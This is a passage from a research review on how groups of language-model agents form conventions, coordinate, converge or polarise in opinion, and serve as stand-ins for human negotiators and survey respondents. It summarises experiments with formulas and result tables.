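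"Misaligned" here means only that the group holds the position opposite to the one it reaches from an even start, whether or not that position is harmful. One of the pairs of positions is "cats" and "dogs". The prompt gives no arguments or consequences, so agents have little to go on besides their bias and the count. The experiment supports the claim that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee how a group will behave, but it doesn't show that a group would hold on to a dangerous decision when its members have reasons to object.

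### How little these agents deliberated

Most models in these studies date from 2024, and a few from 2023. The main exception is the study of stuck groups, which used Gemma 3, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 mini from 2025. None of the four studies compares agents that deliberate with agents that don't.

| Study | Reasoning before the choice |
|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Unclear: the prompt says "think step by step", but the article doesn't give the order of reasoning and answer |
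| Flint and colleagues | None: the answer comes first |
| De Marzo and colleagues, majority force | None: the reply contains only the choice |
| De Marzo and colleagues, stuck groups | Thinking off where the model has it, or minimal for GPT-5 mini |

Flint and colleagues also let agents exchange short messages, such as a brief reason for their choice. Populations still developed biases, which grew with population size. However, sending a partner a reason is different from deliberating before choosing.

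The evidence on reasoning comes from other coordination games, mostly with two players.

### Predicting the partner, and how deeply

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. A fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own improved coordination, including with human players.

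Prediction can also go wrong when both players predict each other. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of reasoning about others. A level-0 agent doesn't predict its partner, a level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1. In the paper's simplest game, two agents choose between A and B and each earn 5 points only if they choose differently.

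Suppose a level-0 agent picks A. A level-1 agent expects A and picks B, and a level-2 agent expects B and picks A. Agents one level apart therefore coordinate by picking different options, while two agents at the same level, or at levels 0 and 2, pick the same option and fail. As this reasoning predicts, pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points in every condition. The other pairs earned nothing when agents saw only the last round, and between 0 and 22 points on average when they saw how often their partner had chosen each option. In a cooking task with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart needed 44 to 51 steps and the others needed 84 to 100.

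More reasoning about others therefore does not always help, even if every step is correct. Mu and colleagues built an agent that tracks which level of reasoning has best predicted its partner and responds accordingly.

The problem seems specific to games that reward different choices. If agents want to match and all expect a level-0 agent to pick A, agents at every level pick A. But the problem can return after a failed match. If one agent said Q and the other said M, and each expects the other to repeat its choice, each switches to the other's choice and they fail again, as A and B would have if they had met twice in a row.

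### More reasoning in one-shot matching

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make the same choice without any history of past interactions. People often manage this by picking an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger.

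The researchers used 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where mⱼ of the n players choose option j. If ten players face four options and split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the index is 42/90 = 0.47. Multiplying by the number of options gives 1.87, where a value of about 1 is what random choice would produce.

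Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B from low to medium to high did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The reasoning traces became more elaborate but often ended with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option on the list. That rule fails when each player sees the options in a different order.

The test may even overstate how well this rule works. Each question appeared in only three orders, with 30 runs for each. If the index pools all 90 answers, a model that always took the first option would give matching answers in about a third of pairs, however many options there were. For a question with ten options, that would be more than three times the rate expected by chance.

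What the models reasoned about affected coordination more than how much they reasoned. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, while asking for the most culturally relevant one brought a mixed group of models to or above the human level. Even the low setting allows some reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether models would coordinate better with none.

### Thinking about others in groups of ten

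In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups in which agents must complement each other rather than agree. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137, and every agent searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two rounds total 130 and 140, and the group is stuck because ten equal whole numbers can't add up to 137. It would succeed if, for example, seven agents guessed 14 and three guessed 13.

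Riedl compared a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a persona, and one that also told agents to think step by step about what others might guess. GPT-4.1 played 200 games with each prompt.

Agents that respond to the same feedback can look coordinated without adapting to each other. Riedl therefore measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and compared the result with shuffled versions of the same game. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the round's total but removes any lasting roles. Another reorders the rounds, which breaks the link between one round and later ones. Only a result above the shuffled level counts as evidence of coordination.

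Only groups instructed to think about others scored clearly above the level expected after rearranging the rounds. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so the instruction changed how agents' guesses fitted together without clearly helping them win.

The conclusion also depends on the measure. Riedl separately tested for synergy, which is information about the next round that two agents' guesses contain together but not individually. Synergy was significant in 37% of games with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and 18% with the added instruction.

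Four other models played 100 games with each prompt:

| Success rate | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The last two columns differ only in the added instruction. With it, success rose by 2 points in one model and fell by 4 to 13 points in the others. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that thinking about others helped. The instruction also included a request for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting others from that of reasoning more.

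Qwen3 agents often got caught in loops. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent would keep rereading the rules instead of concluding that others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction for agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Riedl calls Qwen3 a reasoning model, but the version used, Instruct 2507, has no separate thinking mode, so the loops occurred in its ordinary written replies.

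### Testing conventions with deliberating agents

A researcher can start by measuring the majority force, which takes only 2,200 calls per reasoning setup. The researcher shows one model lists of 49 other agents at 11 levels of support, from none to all of them, and requests 200 choices at each level. Fitting the curve to these choices gives β and h for each setup.

Soffer and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting halved conformity to a wrong majority, which suggests that β might fall. But their questions had right answers that the model could work out. An agent choosing between two meaningless letters may instead reason that following the majority is the only sensible rule, which would raise β.

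Either change could greatly affect groups. If β fell from 2 to 1.5, the largest group able to reach full consensus would shrink from about 55 agents to 20. The strongest bias under which a group could still get stuck on the disfavored choice would fall from 0.27 to 0.14. These predictions hold only if deliberating agents follow the same curve, so the researcher should check the fit first and then confirm the result in complete runs.

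The naming game needs a different test because its agents respond to their own histories. Giving the model the short histories from the two-letter game, with reasoning on and off, would show whether reasoning removes or strengthens the asymmetry between Q and M, and whether agents still switch after every failure.

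## Testing whether opinions converge or polarise

Opinions on a policy differ from the letters of the naming game because agents can compromise on them and a model often favours one side before any discussion starts. Researchers usually score each opinion on a scale, such as from 1 for strong opposition to 5 for strong support, and track the scores from round to round. Social scientists wrote equations for this process decades before language models existed, and researchers now compare agents' behaviour with those equations.

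### Three classical models

In the DeGroot model of 1974, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours':

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Each agent's weights w add up to 1. If two agents hold opinions 1 and 3 and give both equal weight, they both move to 2 and stay there. Under fairly mild conditions, a connected group eventually agrees.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an attachment λ to the agent's first view:

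xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + λ xᵢ(0)

With λ = 0.3, the same two agents settle at 1.7 and 2.3. They keep listening to each other but never fully agree.

In bounded-confidence models, agents listen only to others whose opinions are close enough to their own. According to *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), these models explain how stable clusters of opinion arise. For example, if four agents at 1, 2, 4 and 5 ignore anyone more than 1.5 points away, the first two converge on 1.5 and the other two on 4.5. The two pairs then ignore each other permanently.

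An average can't fall outside the range of its inputs, so opinions in all three models stay within the range where the group started. Separate camps can persist within that range, but opinions can become more extreme than the starting extremes only if another force is added, such as agents moving away from those they disagree with.

### A pull towards the model's own answer

Language models bring a force of their own. Suppose a model tends towards 5 on some question, whatever opinion its prompt assigns. Two agents at 1 and 3 first average to 2, then move 30% of the way towards 5:

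2 + 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 2.9

Both agents start the next round at 2.9, so averaging changes nothing, but the pull moves them to 3.53. This is outside the range they started from, and they continue towards 5. Each agent would have drifted to 5 alone, but an observer could easily conclude that they had radicalised each other.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how much this pull matters. Groups of 30 agents posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using small Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 models. A separate program scored each post from about −1 to 1 by comparing it with a text in favour and a text against. The researchers then fitted versions of this equation:

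next opinion = λₛ · own current opinion + λₙ · neighbours' average + λ₀ · own first opinion + λ_b · b

Here b is the opinion towards which all agents drift, and the four weights add up to 1. The researcher pools every step from every run and uses ordinary least squares to find the weights that best predict the next score from the other three scores and a constant. The constant equals λ_b · b, and λ_b is 1 minus the sum of the other three weights, so dividing the constant by λ_b gives b.

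On runs not used to fit the model, adding the pull cut the error in predicted mean opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and 56% to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma the effect varied by topic, and the error rose slightly on climate change. Adding agents' attachment to their first views, or extra weight for like-minded neighbours, barely improved the predictions.

The fitted weights show that the starting opinions had little effect. For Gemma on gun control, the weights were 0.66 on the agent's current opinion, 0.16 on its neighbours' opinions, 0.002 on its first opinion and 0.17 on a preferred opinion of 0.40. With these weights, the group's average settles at about 0.40. Starting everyone at −1 instead of 1 would change that average by only about 0.02.

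However, the pull is better at explaining where a group goes than how far apart its members stay. Adding it left the error in the predicted variance of opinions about the same, and variance matters most for polarisation. Equations with no influence from neighbours also did remarkably well, and sometimes best. Part of the pull could come from the scoring, because the program scored an agent's assigned stance until its first post and scored its posts after that. If posts score higher than one-line stances for the same opinion, the fitted b will be too high.

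Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, give each agent its own preferred answer, which they call an anchor. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their probabilities for five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. In one Llama-3.1-70B run, the probability assigned to the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value. Llama agents exceeded the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

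The equation with anchors fitted the observed runs best for all three models, as expected of the equation with the most adjustable numbers. Predicting changes in unseen runs is a harder test:

| Share of variation explained in unseen runs | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

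Only Llama clearly passes the test. The negative value means that the anchors predicted less accurately than assuming the average change every time. An anchor can also be wrong. Llama groups favoured the right disease in 43% of runs, and groups of the other two models did so in 57%.

### Spread, extremity and camps

Researchers use the word "polarisation" for several different quantities. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, score opinions from −2 to 2 and define polarisation as the average distance from neutral. A separate fragmentation index compares the shares of supporters and opponents, and equals 1 when the two are the same size. Three invented groups of ten show why no single measure is enough:

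| Group | Variance | Distance from neutral | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Five at −2, five at 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One at −1, eight at 0, one at 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Only the second group has split into firm camps, but distance from neutral doesn't distinguish it from a unanimous group, and the fragmentation index doesn't distinguish it from a group that is almost entirely neutral.

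### Groups that agree, and often on one side

Early experiments suggested that agents tend to agree unless prompted otherwise. In 2024, Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues found that networked agents moved towards accurate positions and split only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias, a tendency to believe what supports one's existing view.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found the same contrast in five newer models. Each population had two communities with opposing views. The gap between them shrank to 38–55% of its original size with a default prompt but hardly changed with induced confirmation bias. No model moved away from a hostile neighbour, so these agents lacked the repulsion that would drive the communities further apart.

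*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) included the no-contact control described earlier. For every group, the researchers also ran the same 25 agents alone, with each agent rereading only its own previous text. The agents ran on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country. Their assigned opinions were balanced around neutral on a scale from −1 to 1.

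| Condition | Variance in round 10 | Average loss since round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.324 | 44% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.075 | 86% |
| Ring of neighbours with some shortcuts | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 0.097 | 82% |

Groups ended with less variance in opinion than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. But much of the drop in variance also occurred when agents had no contact, and almost all of this solo drop came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt asked agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so some of the early drop may reflect the change in instructions rather than a change of view.

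In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still took a side was on the same one. The groups moved further from neutral instead of settling on a compromise. Their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while in solo runs it fell to 0.60. A fixed pull towards the model's answer can't easily explain this difference. In Probine and colleagues' equation, listening to neighbours brings agents closer together but hardly changes where their average goes, so groups should end no further from neutral than solo agents. Here, reading many texts on one side seems to have pushed agents beyond the average of what they read. This resembles the majority force that De Marzo and colleagues measured.

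The agents split into two firm camps in only 2 of the 108 runs, with at least seven agents on each side holding a clear or strong opinion. This is surprising because 13 of the 25 agents were instructed to show confirmation bias. The other 12 may have been enough to prevent a split, but Fadel and colleagues did not test the effect of that instruction separately.

Fadel and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature Communications* study by Jinghua Piao and colleagues in which networked agents polarised rather than converged, and clustered with similar agents. Such clustering can preserve opposing groups even if no agent's opinion moves further from its opponents' opinions, because agents rarely read opposing views.

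A small minority can also move a whole group. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) placed up to ten agents with a fixed opinion of 2 in groups of 50, where the other agents started neutral or moderate. With ten fixed agents, the others moved 1.49 to 1.92 points towards them in ten rounds, depending on the topic. Without fixed agents, the group still moved 0.66 to 0.78 points towards support on three of the four topics, which again suggests that the model itself biases opinions.

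Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language models amplify minority influence more than classical models predict, because opinions in their Friedkin-Johnsen simulation moved only 0.47 points. But they set the simulated agents' attachment to their initial opinions at 0.5 rather than fitting it to the language-model agents. Without that attachment, the simulation would use simple averaging, and the gap to the fixed opinion would shrink to 39/49 of its size each round. Agents starting at 0 would then move 1.80 points in ten rounds, about as much as the language-model agents did.

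### Networks and personalities

Homophily, the tendency of agents to link with similar agents, limits how often those with opposing views interact. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied homophily from 0 to 1 among 100 agents. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, with half starting at each extreme of opinion.

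Llama 3.2 agents moved quickly towards agreeing with the statement when homophily was low, but spread over several opinions when it was at its maximum. Gemma 3 agents stayed evenly split at every level. When the prompt also described their neighbours' opinions, Gemma agents moved towards agreement at low homophily but remained split at the maximum. Maximum homophily can therefore prevent a shift in opinion, but whether agents shift at low homophily depends on the model and on whether the prompt describes their neighbours' opinions.

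Under this experiment's debate rules, an agent that rejected an argument moved one step away from its opponent, even if the model merely found the argument weak. If camps grow apart, this repulsion rule is therefore part of the cause. Cau and colleagues also generated only one network for each level of homophily, so their ten runs per setting don't show how much results vary between networks of the same kind.

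The number of agents that each agent reads may matter as much as who those agents are. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, the final spread of opinions among Claude agents averaged 6.9 on a sparse ring and 0.2 when all agents were linked to each other, with three runs per network. Fadel and colleagues also found the least variance when every agent read every other. But their networks differed in both shape and number of neighbours, and the difference in variance was no longer significant when they used the agents' self-declared opinions.

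In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the agents' personalities. In 991 simulations, 100 agents with assigned personality traits posted, replied and followed each other on a simulated platform. Bin Tareaf measured their opinions on a scale from −3 to 3 by questioning them privately. Populations with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less segregated into camps.

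The average personality of a population also affected how widely opinions spread. On the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the variance of opinions on gun control averaged 1.34 in the baseline, 0.30 in highly agreeable populations and 2.71 in highly neurotic ones. In the example runs, agreeable agents ended up split 98 to 2 and neurotic agents 51 to 49.

High segregation can be misleading when nearly all agents agree. With a 98 to 2 split, about 96% of randomly drawn links would join agents on the same side, compared with about half for a 51 to 49 split. Some of the segregation in uniform populations therefore results from the uneven split itself, which is why Bin Tareaf reads this measure alongside the variance. The platform's feed also favoured posts from like-minded authors, so the study included runs without that preference.

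### Social networks made up of agents

Simulations last for a few dozen rounds, but some agents have interacted online for much longer. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year on Chirper.ai, a social media platform run by language models. As in human networks, similar agents were more likely to be connected, and agents influenced one another, but toxic posting had a different structure.

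These observations show that homophily and social influence also occur outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Connected agents may resemble each other because they chose similar contacts, became more alike after connecting, or run on models with the same leanings. The last possibility is hard to rule out on a live platform, where researchers can't rerun the same agents without contact.

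### What is known about reasoning

None of these experiments compares one model with reasoning on and off while keeping everything else the same, though three come close enough to be mistaken for such a test.

Berjawi and colleagues cite a study of funding decisions as evidence that reasoning affects consensus. In an earlier version of that study, *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 agents discuss whether a project should get full, partial or no funding. Agents that chose from these three options mostly reached consensus on partial funding, while agents that replied in free form ended with more varied opinions.

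Free-form replies give a model room to reason, but they also let it name any amount or avoid naming one. In most Mistral groups, the majority of agents ended up not naming an amount. The comparison is therefore between answer formats, and reasoning is only one thing that may have differed. Memory of past opinions also mattered. When half the Llama 3 agents started out favouring full funding for a neutral project and half favouring none, 82% ended at partial funding without this memory and 62% with it.

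Lin and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models in five-round forum discussions. OpenAI's o1-mini moved towards the majority at 3.13% of opportunities, compared with 19.45% for GPT-4o. Reasoning models also more often kept a group of strong opponents. This suggests that reasoning helps agents keep their assigned views, but o1-mini and GPT-4o also differ in training, and the groups classed as non-reasoning included smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

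Fadel and colleagues kept the same models but changed how they reasoned. One prompt required each agent to write a sentence about the everyday concerns of its role, such as nurse or accountant, and to reason from it. Variance in round 10 rose from 0.113 to 0.187, and groups took about one round longer to lose half of their initial variance. Runs ending in complete consensus fell from 21 to 5, but another 42 ended with no agents on one side, up from 32. The prompt also told agents that the number of people holding a view is never a reason to adopt it, and this instruction alone could have produced the effect.

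### An experiment that varies only reasoning

A suitable experiment would use one model in the four matched conditions described earlier: answer-only, filler, prompted reasoning and native reasoning. Half the agents would start at −1 and half at 1, in two communities with some links between them. Each condition would also need solo runs, and a version with the question reversed so that a preference for the word "agree" isn't mistaken for a political opinion.

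Writing an argument is itself a form of reasoning, so letting agents write posts could blur the difference between reasoning setups. Reasoning agents may also write more persuasive posts, which would change what their neighbours read. To avoid both problems, agents can give only a score, and the program can attach a prewritten argument for that score. A second experiment could then let agents write their own posts.

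Fitting the equation separately to each condition would show what reasoning changes:

| Effect of reasoning | Solo runs | Group runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger pull to the model's answer | Faster drift to one side | Both communities move to that side |
| Stronger attachment to first views | Less drift | The communities stay apart |
| More weight on neighbours | No clear change | The communities merge sooner |

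Even a small change in attachment could decide whether camps survive. If a fifth of each agent's neighbours belong to the other community, the neighbours' averages differ by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the gap between the communities. The pull towards b moves both communities equally and cancels out, so the gap settles at

D = 2λ₀ / (1 − λₛ − 0.6λₙ)

Suppose an agent's current opinion has a weight of 0.6 and its neighbours' opinions have a weight of 0.15. With an attachment of 0.02, similar to the values that Probine and colleagues found, the original gap of 2 shrinks to 0.13. If reasoning raised the attachment to 0.15, the gap would settle at 0.97, leaving the population visibly divided.

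## Using agents as stand-ins for people: whether reasoning helps

Suppose 70% of people accept an offer and 30% refuse it. An agent that works out that accepting pays more and always accepts has found the best move. But a simulation full of such agents contains no refusals, so it can't show what refusals lead to.

### The best move and the spread of moves

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, measure how well a model reproduces such a spread with the score

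S = 100 · [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)]

P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's, and U is an even split across the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores 0.

The agent that always accepts is 0.3 away from the people in the example, while an even split is only 0.2 away. Its score is therefore 100 · (1 − 0.3/0.2) = −50. Giving the most popular answer every time is a worse simulation than tossing a coin. (For the denominator, Hu and colleagues use the average distance across a dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly.)

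The way developers train models helps explain why a good solver can be a poor sampler. Predicting human text penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to anything people actually write, so the model has to leave room for refusals. Later training with rewards works differently. In a common version, which also penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour, the ideal probabilities are

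q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where p is the original probability of answer x, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If accepting earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0 and β is 0.25, the odds of accepting rise from 7:3 to about 127:1. Refusals fall from 30% of answers to less than 1%.

### Negotiating a regulation

Andric tested whether native reasoning makes agents better stand-ins for negotiators. The design imitates negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency has the affected parties bargain over a rule before adopting it. In the first scenario, a market authority, two financial firms, a trade association and a public-interest group discuss limits on trading. The second has the same participants, but the industry takes a united position. The third is about whose electricity is cut first in an emergency.

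Five agents share up to 15 turns. On its turn, an agent sees its private goals and the last five public moves. It then supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counterproposal or leaves, and adds a short rationale. All agents know that the authority will decide any issue still open after the last turn.

A fixed rule classifies how each run ends, based on its last ten turns. A compromise requires concessions in at least 30% of these turns, from at least two agents. A consensus requires support or concessions in at least 80% of them, including every turn of the final round. If neither condition is met, the run counts as ending without agreement, unless an agent walked out.

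Andric ran each combination of model, scenario and condition 15 times. The table adds up the three scenarios.

| Runs ending in agreement | Basic prompt | Native reasoning | Self-written notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | No such mode | 32 of 45 |

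Runs with the notebook (the five-field private notes described earlier) usually ended in agreement. Without it, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, including all 135 with native reasoning.

Reasoning changed how some agents negotiated. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's reasoning agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. Yet in every run, at least one agent was still rejecting a core demand in the final turns, most often the utilities' request to recover their costs. A researcher who checked only for variety and willingness to compromise would have approved this model. By contrast, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on made a counterproposal on all 675 of its turns.

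The basic prompt had already produced almost no agreement, so the experiment couldn't have detected a further drop caused by reasoning. That prompt also asked for a line of interpretation before the action, so it wasn't strictly answer-only. Native reasoning failed to improve a poor simulation, but the experiment couldn't show whether it would make a good one worse.

### What the controls rule out

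| Variation | Runs | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, larger output limit | 90 | 0 |
| Notebooks on generic topics | 60 | 0 |
| Free-form private thinking | 15 | 0 |
| Ready-made record of concessions, read-only | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, native reasoning, larger output limit | 45 | 2 |
| Notebook without the vocabulary of concessions | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, notebook plus native reasoning (first scenario) | 15 | 12 |

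Agreement became common only when agents wrote their own notes on the negotiation. Most of these controls used only Gemini, so other models might respond to a different kind of help.

The two DeepSeek agreements show that the result of zero in 135 doesn't always hold. With the same output limit and reasoning off, DeepSeek reached no agreements in 45 runs, but a difference of two would arise by chance about half the time.

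The program counted unreadable replies as opposition, but that can't explain the main result either. Andric recoded them all as concessions, the assumption most favourable to agreement. In the main comparison, this changed the outcome of at most 3 of 15 runs in any group with native reasoning.

The check was necessary because every GPT-5.2 call in an earlier batch of the electricity scenario had returned an error during a provider outage. The program recorded each error as opposition, so the batch showed the same universal disagreement as the real experiment. Andric discarded the batch and ran the scenario again.

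### Agents that follow written rules

Andric had simple programs play the first scenario, with 15 runs for each population, to check whether any negotiator could reach agreement under these rules. If none could, the results would provide little evidence about language models.

| How the programs behave | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Concede more readily as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random actions | 13 |
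| A mixture of strategies | 13 |
| Support a deal once others have softened enough | 7 |
| Mostly wait for somebody else to concede first | 0 |
| Never concede | 0 |

The first kind of program concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, where β ranges from 0.5 to 3 across agents. With β = 1, the probability is 33% on turn 5 and 67% on turn 10. The programs that never concede behave like GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. Those that wait for others resemble DeepSeek, since they often soften their positions but never close a deal.

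### A screen for implausible results

No human group played these negotiations, so Andric couldn't compare the agents' results with a distribution of human results. Andric instead rejects any setup in which nearly every run ends the same way, because no documented form of multi-party bargaining has such uniform outcomes.

Fifteen failures in 15 runs don't prove a true failure rate of 100%. Andric uses the Wilson interval, which contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. When the observed share is 1, the lower limit satisfies

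1 − p = 1.96 · √[p(1 − p) / n]

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives n(1 − p) = 3.84p, so

p = n / (n + 3.84)

For 15 runs, the limit is 15/18.84 = 0.80. Pooling the 135 runs with native reasoning raises it to 0.97, but pooling means treating the three models and three scenarios as one population.

The screen also rejects agents that almost always agree. With the notebook, Gemini's agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs, a rate whose 95% interval starts at 82%. These runs show that agreement was possible, but the notebook doesn't make Gemini a realistic negotiator. GPT-5.2 with the notebook agreed in 7 of 15 runs of the second scenario and would pass, but its 95% interval runs from 25% to 70%, so passing is weak evidence that it matches people closely.

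A single group of 15 failures is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the research Andric cites, real negotiated rulemaking fails to reach full consensus in about two-thirds of cases, which isn't far below 0.80. The stronger evidence is that the same result recurred across models and scenarios.

### Was holding out rational?

Unresolved issues go to the authority without penalty to anyone, so a party that concedes may get nothing in return. On this view, the agents negotiated sensibly and the game is flawed.

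Andric replies that the programs reached agreement under the same deadline, as did the same models once they had notebooks. DeepSeek's agents also softened their positions repeatedly, which they wouldn't be expected to do if they were deliberately holding out.

This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was in the agents' interest. The scenarios assign no payoffs, and the successful programs conceded because Andric wrote them to. But even if holding out was the agents' best move, they would still be poor stand-ins for people if people would have conceded. Testing that would require human negotiators playing under the same rules.

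### Fidelity in single answers

Most other evidence comes from models that answer alone. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models. The best score was 40.80 out of 100. More reasoning made little difference:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 40.80 | 39.46 |
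| GPT-4.1, without and with chain of thought | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without and with chain of thought | 32.89 | 33.16 |

These models had to forecast what percentage of a group would choose each option, which is a different task from acting as a member of the group. A model could perfectly forecast a 70–30 split between accepting and rejecting offers and still accept every offer when it plays one of the people.

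Other tests of reasoning had similar results. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent gain from thinking mode when Qwen3 models simulated users, and some models did worse with it. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning was barely better than GPT-4.1 without it at matching people's first clicks, though this comparison also changes the model. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), chain of thought raised the models' learning scores above human level and made them vary less, so the models did the task better but were less accurate stand-ins for the range of human behavior.

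Training seems to matter more than deliberating before an answer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to the person's actual next response. Models trained only to predict text did better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for instruction-tuned ones. These effects are small, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the drop grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The models wrote no reasoning before the predicted response, so the study measures the effect of reasoning training, not of deliberation.

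Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning had a more mixed effect, improving scores where people mostly agreed and lowering them where people were divided. The two effects balanced at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, or a split of roughly 76 to 24 for two options. Large instruction-tuned models beat their untuned versions overall, probably because forecasting a described group, unlike continuing a transcript, requires following instructions. The comparison also varied the answer format, since tuned models stated percentages while Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' probabilities directly.

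Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on risky choices. For example, a player who maximises expected payoff would choose a 70% chance of $100, worth $70 on average, over a certain $65, though many people would take the $65. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with such a player's at 0.86 to 1, while people's correlated at only 0.14.

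Conversational models were usually slightly closer to people, but no leading model's correlation with human choices exceeded 0.42. Like the reasoning models, people were less affected than conversational models when the options were reordered or gains were described as losses. Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't make a model human-like, because it can replace excessive consistency with sensitivities that people don't have. Ge and colleagues tested only three basic pairs of gambles, which they think bring out people's departures from payoff maximisation.

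### When reasoning brings models closer to people

When people do well on a task, a model that solves it better can also imitate them better. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had players identify which of four buttons was most likely to show red. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players chose which buttons to test over 2 to 15 rounds, then named one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy and 25% for guessing.

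Extended reasoning made models combine evidence in a more human-like way. The loss in success rate from poor conclusions shrank by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices of what to test shrank by only 3.0. Models still chose their tests less well than people did.

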